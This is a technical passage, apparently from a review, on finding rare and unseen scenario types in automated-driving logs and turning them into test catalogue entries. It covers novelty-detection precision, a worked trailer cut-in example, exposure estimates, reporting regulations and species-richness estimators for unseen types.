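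"Rare", "hard" and "dangerous" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night driving as part of its "long tail" because 88% of its scenarios take place by day, and includes overtaking and lane changes for similar reasons. All three are rare in the dataset but common on the road. A distant pedestrian half hidden by parked cars is common in towns but hard to detect. Tailgating on a motorway is dangerous but neither rare nor hard to detect.

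*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) distinguishes rare examples from hard ones. Its detector, which finds vehicles in lidar data, may do badly on an oddly shaped trailer because it was trained on few like it, and more examples should help. It may also do badly on a car 80 metres away because only a handful of laser points hit the car, and more examples won't add the missing points.

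The researchers compared several ways of choosing 1,268 object tracks for people to label. One used disagreement among five detectors that differed only in their random starting values. Another scored each object by −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density of earlier examples around that object in the embedding. They also tried removing hard objects, those more than 50 metres away or with few laser points. As a rough check, they counted vehicles over 7 metres long, which they knew to be uncommon.

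| How the tracks were chosen | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Detector disagreement | 13.7% |
| Detector disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without hard objects | 31.9% |

Removing the hard objects nearly doubled the share of large vehicles among the tracks chosen by disagreement. Some of that increase may be unrelated to rarity, because a lorry reflects more laser points than a small car and so passes the filter more easily. The density results don't have this problem. The objects with the lowest density included flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, along with some labelling mistakes. But like a low-confidence trigger, the method gives no score to a trailer that the detector misses.

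Jiang and colleagues also used the true labels to find tracks where the detector had been wrong or unsure, then retrained it on them. Its average precision on large vehicles was 0.341, compared with 0.355 after training on random tracks, so hard examples were a poor choice for training. They may still belong in a test catalogue, because a car should slow down near a half-hidden pedestrian even if no amount of training data would make the pedestrian easier to detect.

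Danger needs a separate calculation because neither density nor disagreement measures it. One common measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. For the cut-in at 15 metres with a closing speed of 20 km/h, it is 2.7 seconds. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) evaluates its flags for physical risk as well as statistical unusualness.

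### One segment in 10,000

Even an accurate detector returns mostly false alarms when the thing it is looking for is rare. If a share π of the segments belongs to a missing type, and the detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is:

Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one segment in 10,000 is of a type missing from the catalogue, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million segments, it flags 90 of the 100 segments of that type and 9,999 others. Reviewers get about 10,090 flags, and about one in 112 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

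A second filter can help a great deal. If it keeps 90% of the true finds and only 5% of the false alarms, reviewers find a missing type in one clip out of seven. But both filters may let through the same false alarms. For example, a clip of a parade may have an unusual embedding, and a vision-language model may also flag it as unusual, even though the catalogue already has an entry for parades. If the second filter lets through half of the false alarms, most of the benefit disappears.

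| Stage | True finds | False alarms | Precision | Review time at two minutes a clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| With a filter that passes 5% of false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% | 19 hours |
| With a filter that passes 50% of false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 169 hours |

In both cases the filter also discards nine true finds, so the search now misses 19 of the original 100. A filter with the error rates that Adejumo and colleagues measured would leave 70 true finds among about 1,270 clips, or one in 18.

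The 30% that Waymo's reviewers kept for Xu and colleagues' dataset is far better than any of these figures, but the reviewers were looking for much more than types the catalogue lacks. They accepted any rare and challenging driving, including examples of the named categories.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports AUCs above 99% in almost all its tests on unfamiliar conditions, as opposed to unfamiliar objects. Even at an AUC of 99%, an average of 10,000 in every million ordinary segments would still rank above a segment of the missing type.

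### When the "unknown" is already known

Nobody can label examples of a scenario type that nobody has thought of, so researchers hide known types from the software and treat them as unknown, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did with lane changes and cut-ins. Another method is to train on one dataset and take the unknown examples from another.

Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, show how badly using several datasets can mislead. They added a small network to V-JEPA 2, a network from Meta that turns video into embeddings. They trained the small network on clips from the nuScenes dataset to predict each clip's embedding from a partly masked version of the clip, and treated large prediction errors as a sign that a clip was worth reviewing.

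In one test, all 32 routine clips came from nuScenes, while 22 of the 32 clips worth reviewing came from two other datasets. The method achieved an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 for random ranking. The researchers then tested the same trained network on 83 clips, all from nuScenes, of which 20 were worth reviewing. It scored 0.29, against 0.24 for random ranking. In the first test, the method had mostly been distinguishing the datasets by their cameras, colours and streets. Distance to the nearest neighbours scored about the same on the nuScenes clips, at 0.30.

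A simple classifier trained on labelled clips scored 0.50 using the same embeddings, so they contained useful information that the novelty scores did not capture. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 positive clips, and they come from one network and one way of masking. The weakness still matters, because ordinary driving may fill the top of the list when a developer enters a new city or changes its camera supplier. The density score in the Waymo study also rated vehicles from Kirkland, a mostly rainy area, as less familiar.

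Le and colleagues' test has a different flaw. They had no labels for rare events, so they wrote rules for what should count as one, such as poor lane keeping in heavy rain. Of their method's top 100 flags, 84 matched the rules, compared with 65 for a plain isolation forest and 12 for a random selection. But the rules used the same features as the detector, so the test mainly shows that the detector finds combinations its designers already thought unusual. Any flagged scenario that nobody had foreseen would be among the 16 that matched no rule, and would be scored as a mistake.

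*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found two problems with object detection benchmarks. Sets of supposedly unknown objects included known classes, and the standard measures did not penalise a detector for missing an unknown object altogether.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the methods themselves are flawed. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance in its embedding to try to pick out dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, a network trained to tell cut-ins from lane changes may ignore an object falling off a van. Low confidence is also unreliable, since a classifier can be unsure which object to name in a familiar picture that contains several. Adding an "anything else" class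 helps only if its training examples resemble the unknowns that turn up later, and Li and colleagues give automated driving as a case where the unknowns keep changing.

### The case for held-out classes

Tests that use held-out classes are artificial but arguably still informative. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) compared many methods on image benchmarks, some with held-out classes and others with images from other datasets. Methods that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do well on the other, which suggests that the rankings don't depend only on the choice of test. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing new kinds of object separately from new conditions, which would expose the kind of confusion that Pavuluri and colleagues found.

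This is a good reason to use such benchmarks to choose between methods, but a weaker reason to trust the scores as estimates of performance on a fleet log. Wang and colleagues' own results are a reason for caution. The best method on the standard tests had been trained on a collection of outliers, and it struggled on larger benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training and test outliers.

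Another defence is that a detector can select useful clips without recognising novelty perfectly. Jiang and colleagues report that using their method to choose about 3% of the remaining tracks for labelling improved detection of rare objects by 31% over a conventional baseline. Engineers can measure such a gain without labels for everything unknown, although "rare objects" again meant large vehicles, a group chosen in advance.

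Held-out classes also let engineers count what a detector misses. In the worked example, the detector misses 10 segments of the missing type, leaving them among about 990,000 unflagged segments. A reviewer sampling those at random would have to watch about 99,000 clips, or 3,300 hours at two minutes each, to expect to find one. If engineers remove the cut-in entry from the list of known types but leave the cut-ins in the log at their natural frequency, they can count how many the detector fails to flag. Taking the hidden and ordinary segments from the same cars and cities would stop the detector from scoring well just by picking up on where a clip was recorded. The result would still apply only to cut-ins, and other types, such as a ladder falling off a van, might be easier or harder to find.

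## Turning a flagged recording into a catalogue entry

A flagged recording shows one event on one road with one software release, but a catalogue entry has to describe a class of events that engineers can vary and run on later releases.

In an invented example, a test car is driving at 60 km/h on a dual carriageway in late afternoon, with the sun low ahead. A van towing a low, empty flatbed trailer moves into its lane at 40 km/h. The back of the van is 15 metres ahead of the car, but the back of the trailer is only 10. The software tracks the van, misses the trailer and starts to brake gently. The safety driver takes over and brakes hard, and the vehicles do not touch.

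The software had planned to brake at 2 m/s² after half a second, which would have closed the gap by 10.5 metres before the speeds matched. That would have left 4.5 metres behind a van with no trailer, but the car would have hit this van's trailer at a relative speed of about 5 km/h.

### Removing copies and finding the cause

The takeover, the hard braking and a mismatch between radar and camera each triggered a recording, so the developer receives three overlapping clips. A second test car farther back sends a fourth. Software can merge the clips by comparing their times and positions.

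Merging only copies of the same event is safer than also deleting clips that look alike. Deleting similar clips would save review time, since reviewers have already watched hundreds of vans cutting in, but a comparison based on vehicle tracks would treat this clip as one more van and delete it, along with the trailer it shows. The team should also record which clips it merged, because the exposure estimate has to count events.

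To find the cause, engineers run the recorded sensor data through the same release and change one thing at a time. When they add the trailer to the list of detected objects by hand, the planner brakes hard enough, so the fault is in the detector. To learn when the detector misses trailers, they can search the camera images for similar cases with a vision-language model. Suppose they find 12 cut-ins by vehicles towing low trailers. The detector missed the trailer in five of the six with low sun ahead, and in one of the other six. That suggests glare, though a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the sun made no difference.

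Engineers can insert an object by hand only if the software has separate parts. An end-to-end system, which uses a single AI model for the whole driving task, may have no object list to edit. Japan raised this issue in a UN working group in October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper lists poor reproducibility and difficult root-cause analysis among the concerns. Engineers can still edit the trailer out of the images, or move the sun, and see whether the car behaves differently. This tells them which part of the scene matters, which is enough for a catalogue entry. It doesn't tell them what went wrong inside the network, which they may need to know to fix the fault.

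### New type, new range or software fault

The catalogue already contains cut-ins, and the speeds and gap in this one are within its ranges, but it doesn't mention what the other vehicle is towing. The event is also a software fault, which the developer should repair whether or not the catalogue changes. The catalogue's editor has three options.

| Decision | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recording as a regression test, rerun on each release to catch old faults | Little work | Covers one trailer in one light, seen through one set of sensors |
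| Add a type, "cut-in by a vehicle towing a low trailer" | Trailer failures get their own line in the results | Misses the same trailer in a merge or a queue |
| Add a "towed object" field to every type that has a vehicle ahead | Covers merges and queues as well | Multiplies the combinations to test, and old recordings need new labels |

The third option seems best here because the fault occurs with the trailer in different manoeuvres. But three kinds of trailer and two positions of the sun would multiply the number of combinations for each affected type by six.

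Other recordings would need different changes. A falling ladder would require a new scenario type, and a cut-in at 4 metres would require a wider distance range for the existing cut-in type. If an earlier test pass is no longer valid, engineers would only need to rerun the old tests.

### How general to make the description

The narrowest description is the recording itself, with a white van, a 10-metre gap and that particular junction. It tests only one moment, and a detector retrained on the clip might pass by recognising this trailer. "A slower vehicle cuts in" is too general because it repeats the existing entry, which groups the trailer with hatchbacks.

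Engineers can look for a level in between by changing one detail at a time in simulation and checking whether the failure remains. Suppose it remains when they change the van's colour or add a bend in the road, but disappears when they raise the trailer's bed from 0.5 to 1.1 metres or put the sun behind the car. The description could then read: "A vehicle towing a low trailer moves into the ego vehicle's lane, close ahead and travelling more slowly, with the sun low ahead."

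It is better for a catalogue entry to list the trailer's height, its load and the light as fields that testers can vary than to fix them at the values where one detector failed. Those values are specific to the release that failed. Another company's camera might cope with glare but miss a dark trailer in shade.

### Generating values from 12 recordings

Replaying the 12 recordings would cover only a little of the variety on the road. de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, generate further versions without assuming in advance what shape a speed profile has or how the parameters are distributed. Applied to the trailer, their method has four steps:

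1. Describe each recording with as many numbers as it needs. The van's speed and sideways position at 50 moments, plus the lane width and the duration, make 102.
2. Weight the numbers, so that 50 speeds don't swamp a single lane width, and subtract the average recording.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which expresses each recording as the average plus a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation they explain. Keep only the first d patterns.
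4. Estimate how the amounts of these patterns are distributed, using kernel density estimation. This places a small bump of probability on each observed recording and adds up the bumps. With the usual bell-shaped bump, drawing a new scenario means picking a recording at random, nudging its amounts slightly and converting the result back into speeds and positions.

Step 3 approximates recording i, after weighting, as:

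xᵢ ≈ μ + Σ σⱼ vᵢⱼ uⱼ, for j from 1 to d

Here μ is the average, uⱼ is a pattern, σⱼ is its overall strength and vᵢⱼ is the amount of it in recording i. One pattern might be moving across more quickly, and another slowing down afterwards. The generated cut-ins lose detail if d is too small, but if it is too large, there are too few recordings to estimate the distribution.

With 12 recordings, that second problem is severe. Once engineers subtract the average, the recordings contain at most 11 independent patterns, so every generated cut-in is a mixture of the 12 recorded ones. If all 12 vans held a steady speed, every generated van will too, and the tests will never include one that cuts in and then brakes. Any bias in the search also carries over into the generated cut-ins. If most of the recordings came from takeovers, close cut-ins will be too common.

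De Gelder and colleagues also propose a score for how well the generated scenarios match the observed ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to become the other. A good score means that the generated cut-ins resemble the 12 recordings, but those recordings may be unlike the rest of the traffic.

Engineers could instead take the gaps and speeds from thousands of ordinary cut-ins and only the trailer's dimensions from the 12. This assumes that people towing trailers cut in like everyone else, but a driver used to the van alone may forget the 5 metres of trailer behind it.

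### Estimating exposure

If triggers selected the 12 recordings, they can't be used to estimate how often the situation occurs. A direct estimate requires complete logs. Suppose 20,000 hours of them contain four cut-ins by low trailers with the sun low ahead. That is one per 5,000 hours, but with only four events the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 2,000 hours to one per 18,000.

The alternative is to multiply rates that are easier to measure. If there are two cut-ins an hour, one in 500 involves a low trailer, and the sun is low ahead for a twentieth of driving time, the result is 2 × 1/500 × 1/20, again one per 5,000 hours. This assumes that trailers and low sun are independent, which they probably aren't, because builders and gardeners often drive home with empty trailers in the late afternoon. The two estimates agree here only because the numbers are invented. With real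 data, a large difference between them would be a reason to check for such a link.

### Rebuilding the event

Engineers have three main ways to run the event again.

| Method | What responds to the software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the sensor data | Nothing | The images stop matching once the software would have driven differently |
| Replay the other vehicles' paths | The ego vehicle | The other drivers ignore whatever it does |
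| Simulate reactive road users | The ego vehicle and the others | The result depends on how well the driver models imitate people |

Replaying the sensor data is the natural first test because it uses the real glare. The replay shows whether a new detector finds the trailer, but not whether the car then stops in time. The engineers need a simulation to test that, one in which the car's braking changes its distance to the trailer.

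Many simulations save computing time by giving the planner a perfect list of objects. Such a simulation can't reproduce this failure, because the trailer is always on the list. To reproduce it, the engineers have to either render camera images with realistic glare or delete the trailer from the list whenever the detector would have missed it. Deleting the trailer takes much less computing time, but it assumes the diagnosis is correct, so the test can't confirm it.

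They then run the release that failed and check whether the detector misses the trailer as it did on the road. A collision alone is not enough, because the car could hit the trailer for a different reason, such as simulated brakes that respond late. Results can vary between runs, so the engineers should repeat the test and include a control. Failure in 17 of 20 runs with the trailer, and in none of 20 with a hatchback in the same position, would be convincing. If the release passes every time, either the diagnosis or the rendering is probably wrong. The team can then keep the original sensor data as a detector test and mark the entry as unconfirmed.

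### Why recordings age

A recording can stop being a useful test when the driving software changes, even if the road and traffic stay the same. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* A car on a two-lane motorway is following another vehicle and moves into a gap between two cars in the next lane. The first software version ends up too close to one of them, so the test reveals a fault. A second version keeps larger safety distances, so the gap is too small for it and it stays in its lane. The test no longer includes a lane change, so it can't show whether the new version changes lanes safely.

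Suppose the recorded gap is 40 metres and the new software version requires 45. To test that version, engineers have to widen the gap until the car accepts it, perhaps to 46 metres, and then check the distances. Hauer and colleagues therefore use recordings to identify scenario types, but generate new tests for every software version. They concentrate on the extremes of each type, where failures are more likely.

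The trailer entry stays useful for longer because the van makes the manoeuvre, but plain replay is still a problem. If a later release approaches at 50 km/h instead of 60, it will be 11 metres farther back after four seconds. The van still follows its recorded path, so it moves in with a gap of 21 metres behind the trailer instead of 10. This makes the test easier, and the new release passes whether or not it can detect trailers.

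One remedy is to start the van's move when the test car reaches a set distance behind it, instead of at a set time. A fully reactive van would be more realistic, but it might respond to the approaching car by not cutting in. The simpler scripted van is probably better for this entry, while reactive traffic suits the lane change, where the test partly depends on whether the car behind makes room.

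Each entry should also state what has to happen for a run to count. In the lane-change test, the car must enter the gap, and in the trailer test, the trailer must arrive within a set distance. If that doesn't happen, the result should be "not exercised" instead of "passed". A release that never enters a reasonable gap has a different problem, because it may never be able to leave its lane.

### An admission rule

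A reviewer who did not prepare the entry could admit it if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The raw sensor data show that the event happened.
2. Changing the stated cause changes the outcome.
3. No existing entry, tested across its full ranges, produces the same failure for the same reason.
4. The rebuilt event reproduces the failure, and a control without the stated cause does not.
5. Another engineer, given only the description, can pick the matching recordings out of a mixed set.

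The third condition takes the most computing time, but without it the catalogue will fill up with near-copies. The fifth catches descriptions that are too vague or that rely on something only the writer knows. The rule doesn't require a second occurrence, because that would keep the falling ladder out of the catalogue until a similar event was recorded. An entry based on a single recording can go in with its exposure marked as unknown.

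This rule suits a catalogue of failures. It would reject an unfamiliar event that the current release handled well, even though a later release might not handle it well. A catalogue meant to describe traffic should include such events too, so its rule should replace the second and fourth conditions with a check that the rebuilt movements match the recorded ones.

The reviewer's decision will be hard to revisit unless the evidence stays with the entry.

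| What to store | For the trailer | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Software release and sensors | The release that failed, with its camera and radar versions | A later pass may be due to a new camera |
| Trigger | Driver takeover | It shows how the search may have skewed the sample |
| Cause and evidence | Missed trailer in low sun, five of six against one of six | Someone with more recordings can overturn it |
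| Exposure | Four events in 20,000 hours | Engineers can add new hours to the old count |
| Condition for a valid run | Trailer arrives 5 to 15 metres ahead | It prevents empty passes |
| Reviewer and date | The person who applied the rule | Later engineers know whom to ask |

*Abstract Scenarios Mining* (Möhlmann, 2019) also recommends recording data quality, such as image resolution and labelling error rates. The method keeps raw recordings, labels, reconstructed scenarios and abstract scenarios in separate databases, so if a better labelling tool becomes available, engineers can redo the later stages without driving the roads again.

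### Passing findings to others

Other companies could use the trailer entry. At one event per 5,000 hours, a developer with ten cars driving eight hours a day would encounter the situation about once every two months, and might not notice it.

ISO 34505:2025, a standard on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them, gives companies a common way to describe such tests but doesn't require anyone to share them. Even if a company does share this recording, a database that stores object lists, as StreetWise does, will lack the trailer unless whoever submits the event adds it by hand.

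Regulators are building a separate route through in-service monitoring, in which manufacturers report how their vehicles perform after approval. According to the European Commission, the European Union's approval rules already require manufacturers to give authorities such data. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) lists this feedback among the sources for new scenarios.

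The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which will be UN Regulation No. 185, also requires reporting, but it is not yet in force. It falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), those countries have six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, each country in that agreement must still bring the text into its own law or explain in writing why it can't.

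Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft that went out for comment in the United States. Manufacturers would promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodically report broader trends. A takeover in a test car would probably not have to be reported, since these duties begin after deployment. Even in a deployed vehicle, a near miss with a trailer might be reported only as part of a trend.

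In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding leading indicators, which measure near misses and risky behaviour before a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tested some on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. Neither indicator would work well for the trailer if the car calculated it from its own detections, because the car would estimate the gap at 15 metres when it was really 10.

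Reports also have to lead to new tests. The Commission's October proposals would explicitly link findings to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval, and would set confidentiality rules for sharing data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' meeting records, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force in September on exchanging scenario-relevant information. Much of this is still being planned. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational.

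### Should sharing be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring companies to share failures is that a company bears the cost of finding and disclosing a failure, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors' passengers and other people on the road. Companies will therefore probably share too little if sharing is voluntary. Consumer Reports wants reports to include whether the system was outside its operational design domain, whether it failed, and whether anyone assisted remotely. It also wants them to include the distance driven, because a crash count means little without it. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

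The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers and suppliers, supports the global regulation but objects to parts of the reporting scheme. US companies already report certain crashes to NHTSA, and the Alliance fears they would have to report them twice. It also considers the thresholds too broad, because "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy and a car might need towing because of minor sensor damage. These are good reasons to improve the definitions but do little to justify opposing reporting itself.

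The Alliance's objection about confidentiality is harder to answer. Reports that include root causes could reveal a company's methods, and the Alliance worries that an assessor who has seen one company's system might judge another by it. US courts could also require a company to hand over these reports in a lawsuit. A manufacturer that expects this has a reason to write only "perception error", which would make the report nearly useless for building a catalogue.

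It may help to separate the scenario from the diagnosis. Other developers need only the description of the trailer, the parameter ranges and the exposure estimate. A rule could require companies to share these through a body that removes their names, and let regulators confidentially inspect the software release, the sensor logs and the explanation of the detector's failure. Competitors might still guess who had trouble with trailers. A company that searches its logs more thoroughly would also have to share more, so the rule would need to include checks on how companies search as well as what they submit.

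## Estimating how many scenario types are still unseen

Mining usually turns up fewer new scenario types as it goes on, so a developer eventually has to decide whether to continue. The coverage measures that de Gelder and colleagues applied to highD can't determine this, because they only compare a catalogue with existing recordings, and their paper leaves completeness to future work.

### Waiting for one undiscovered type

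Hauer and colleagues (2019) treat the question as a coupon collector's problem, in which a collector keeps buying packets of pictures to complete a series. Each recorded segment corresponds to a picture from a packet, and each scenario type corresponds to a different picture in the series.

One method assumes that one undiscovered type exists and that each segment has a probability p of belonging to it. A simulation draws segments at random until every type, including the assumed one, has appeared at least once. Repeating the simulation many times gives the number of segments that was enough in, say, 95% of the runs. A developer who has already collected more segments than that without finding a new type may stop collecting.

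The answer for a single scenario type can be calculated without simulation. If each segment has probability p of containing that type, the chance that n independent segments all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Setting this chance to 5% gives n = ln(20)/p, or roughly 3/p. Most of the simulated results are very close to this value.

| Distribution of known types | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
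|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, ln(20)/p | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |
| Motorway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, 45 types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

The two motorway figures in the last column are about 11% too high. They match the formula's result for p = 0.000009, so an input error seems more likely than a real effect.

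The figure of 46,007 draws has a different explanation. Fifteen of the 30 known city types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the simulation has to draw all of them again before it can finish. After 46,007 draws, a type with probability 0.0001 still has a 1% chance of being missing. With five such types, the chance that at least one is missing would be about 5%, which matches the published figure. The invented type, with probability 0.001, will almost always have appeared long before then.

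So nearly all of those draws are needed only to find types the catalogue already has. An engineer who only wants to know whether a type with p = 0.001 is missing needs about 3,000 segments. The larger figure is still a useful warning, because a city with several known types that rare may well have several unknown ones. Suppose there are 100 undiscovered types, each with probability 0.0001. Any one of them has only a 0.7% chance of not appearing in 50,000 segments, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them won't appear.

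Hauer and colleagues conclude that 50,000 segments from their larger motorway distribution make it 99% certain that no type with a probability of 0.0001 or more is missing. Strictly, the calculation shows that if one such type existed, there was a 99% chance of seeing it within those 50,000 segments. It places no useful limit on the combined share of rarer types. For example, a thousand types with probability 0.00001 each would make up 1% of all driving. Three of the four distributions are invented, and the six-type distribution uses categories that analysts made by hand, so the experiment tests the arithmetic more than how well the method works on real traffic.

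### What one-off sightings reveal

Ecologists have long faced the same problem when estimating how many new species another season of trapping would find. They rely mostly on the species caught once or twice, because a butterfly species caught 500 times doesn't help them estimate how many remain uncaught.

The Good–Turing estimate, which came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, uses only the types seen once. Take one segment out of a log of n segments at random. The chance that no other segment in the log shares its type is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. Now treat that segment as the next one to arrive. The same fraction estimates the chance that the next segment belongs to a type nobody has seen:

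Unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

*On species richness and rarefaction* sets out the algebra. A type with probability pᵢ appears exactly once in n segments with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all types gives the expected value of f₁, the number of types seen exactly once. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the expected total probability of the types missing from a sample of n − 1 segments.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 ten-second segments, about 139 hours of driving, with 12 scenario types seen once and 4 seen twice. The estimated share of driving that belongs to unseen types is 12/50,000, or 0.024%, so the catalogue covers the other 99.976%. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving two hours a day produces 720,000 such segments daily, so it would still meet a type missing from the catalogue about 173 times a day, or once every 12 hours of driving. This estimate is rough, because the count of 12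 could easily have been 6 or 21 by chance, which would put the figure between about 90 and 300 a day.

Estimating the number of unseen types is harder, since any number of extremely rare ones could share the same 0.00024. The statistician Anne Chao's solution, known as Chao1, is a lower bound. Let λ be the number of times a type should appear in the log on average. A rare type then appears zero, one or two times with probabilities of about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each of these over all types gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of types seen never, once and twice. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, guarantees that

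(Σ λe^(−λ))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ)) · (Σ λ²e^(−λ))

The left side is f₁² and the right side is f₀ · 2f₂, so

f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, at least 144/8 = 18 types are unseen. This minimum would equal the true number only if all types were equally common. Real types are not, so the true number is probably higher. A version that corrects for bias in small samples, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), appears in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* and gives 13 here. *Saved in translation*, which applies Chao's method to medieval literature, takes the view that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate point estimate.

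If 18 unlisted types have a combined probability of 0.00024 per segment, each occurs on average once in 75,000 segments. With 50,000 segments, the coupon-collector formula can rule out only types that occur more often than about once in 17,000 segments. The developer's log would therefore pass a test with a threshold of p = 0.0001 even though the fleet encounters unlisted types 173 times a day.

### Species estimates on Dutch driving data

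In *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, a master's thesis written with TNO, Celin (2019) tried ecological estimators on StreetWise data. The data came from twenty people driving a fixed 46 km route near Amersfoort, in dry weather and daylight. Celin divided the area around the ego vehicle, spanning three lanes and reaching 15 metres ahead and behind, into 12 boxes and treated each pattern of occupied boxes as a class. With up to six other vehicles, 2,510 patterns are possible. The data contained 23,412 items in 616 classes, or 24.5% of the possible patterns.

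Celin then treated the total as unknown and estimated it with three methods related to Chao1 that allow for some classes being much more common than others. They gave 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494 classes, which would make the data about half, a third or a seventh complete. The method that gave the lowest figure uses only classes seen no more than a set number of times, and the spread depends on that limit. Celin raised it from the customary 10 to 150, which brought the estimate closer to one of the others.

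With at most three other vehicles, the estimators did much better. The data contained 294 of the 299 possible patterns, and the estimates ran from 295 to 307. The three estimators disagreed by a factor of nearly four when many patterns were still missing, which is when a developer most needs an estimate.

The figure of 2,510 may not be the right target either. It includes every pattern the grid allows, and 924 of those have six vehicles within 15 metres. The drivers met four of these 924, and some of the others may never happen on a real road.

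Celin's counts also show that completeness depends heavily on whether it is measured by classes or by driving. The drivers met only about a quarter of the possible classes. They met 163 of those exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the share of driving in unseen classes is 163/23,412, or 0.7%. A developer could therefore truthfully report coverage of about a quarter of the possible classes or an estimated coverage of more than 99% of driving.

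### When ranges are complete enough

A catalogue can include every scenario type and still describe the values within each type poorly. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) measured this for braking. They extracted about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving and described each by its average deceleration, drop in speed and final speed. They then estimated the distribution of these values by placing a bump of probability at each recorded event, the same method that can generate new cut-ins.

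One completeness measure is the expected squared difference between the estimated distribution and the true one, summed over all values. The true distribution is unknown, so the error is approximated from the curvature of the estimated distribution and the number of events. The measure falls as data accumulate, and the developer stops collecting data when it drops below a threshold.

The number of braking events needed depends heavily on whether deceleration is assumed to be independent of the two speeds. For a threshold of 0.003, about 800 events are enough if it is. If all three are related, about 28,000 are needed, ten times what De Gelder and colleagues had. They suggest a threshold of around 0.001 for analysing edge cases. Extending their fitted curves that far gives roughly 54,000 events with the independence assumption and 13 million without it. Such a long extrapolation is little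 more than a guess, but it suggests that unusual braking needs far more data than ordinary braking.

The measure is best suited to finding missing combinations. It adds up errors over the whole distribution, so common values can dominate it, and a good score doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for the hardest braking.

### Samples that are not independent

All the estimates of unseen types assume that segments are independent draws, but consecutive segments of a log are not independent. If a car follows a horse-drawn carriage for a minute, the log contains six segments of it, and the software counts the carriage as a type seen six times even though there was only one encounter. If five types in the example are like this, counting encounters instead of segments raises the number of types seen once from 12 to 17 and the Chao1 bound from 18 to 36.

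Clips saved by triggers are even worse, because the trigger determines which types appear. A random sample of the fleet's driving avoids both problems, since two segments picked at random from 1,000 cars will rarely show the same event. Keeping 0.1% of the driving gives 720 segments a day, so collecting 50,000 would take about ten weeks.

Labelling mistakes can push the estimate the other way. If a tracking error makes a parked van appear to jump sideways, the software may record a new type seen once. DNA sequencing has the same problem, because misread genes look like rare species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* ignores the observed number of species seen once and estimates that number from species seen more often. For driving engineers, it is easier to watch the 12 clips. If half of them are errors, the unseen share halves to 0.00012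 and the Chao1 bound drops to between four and five types.

The estimate also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. A log recorded in July can only be used to estimate how many of July's scenario types are still unseen, and Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving on flat land is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Logs recorded before people began to ride electric scooters could not have been used to estimate how often vehicles would encounter them.

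### Splitting types more finely

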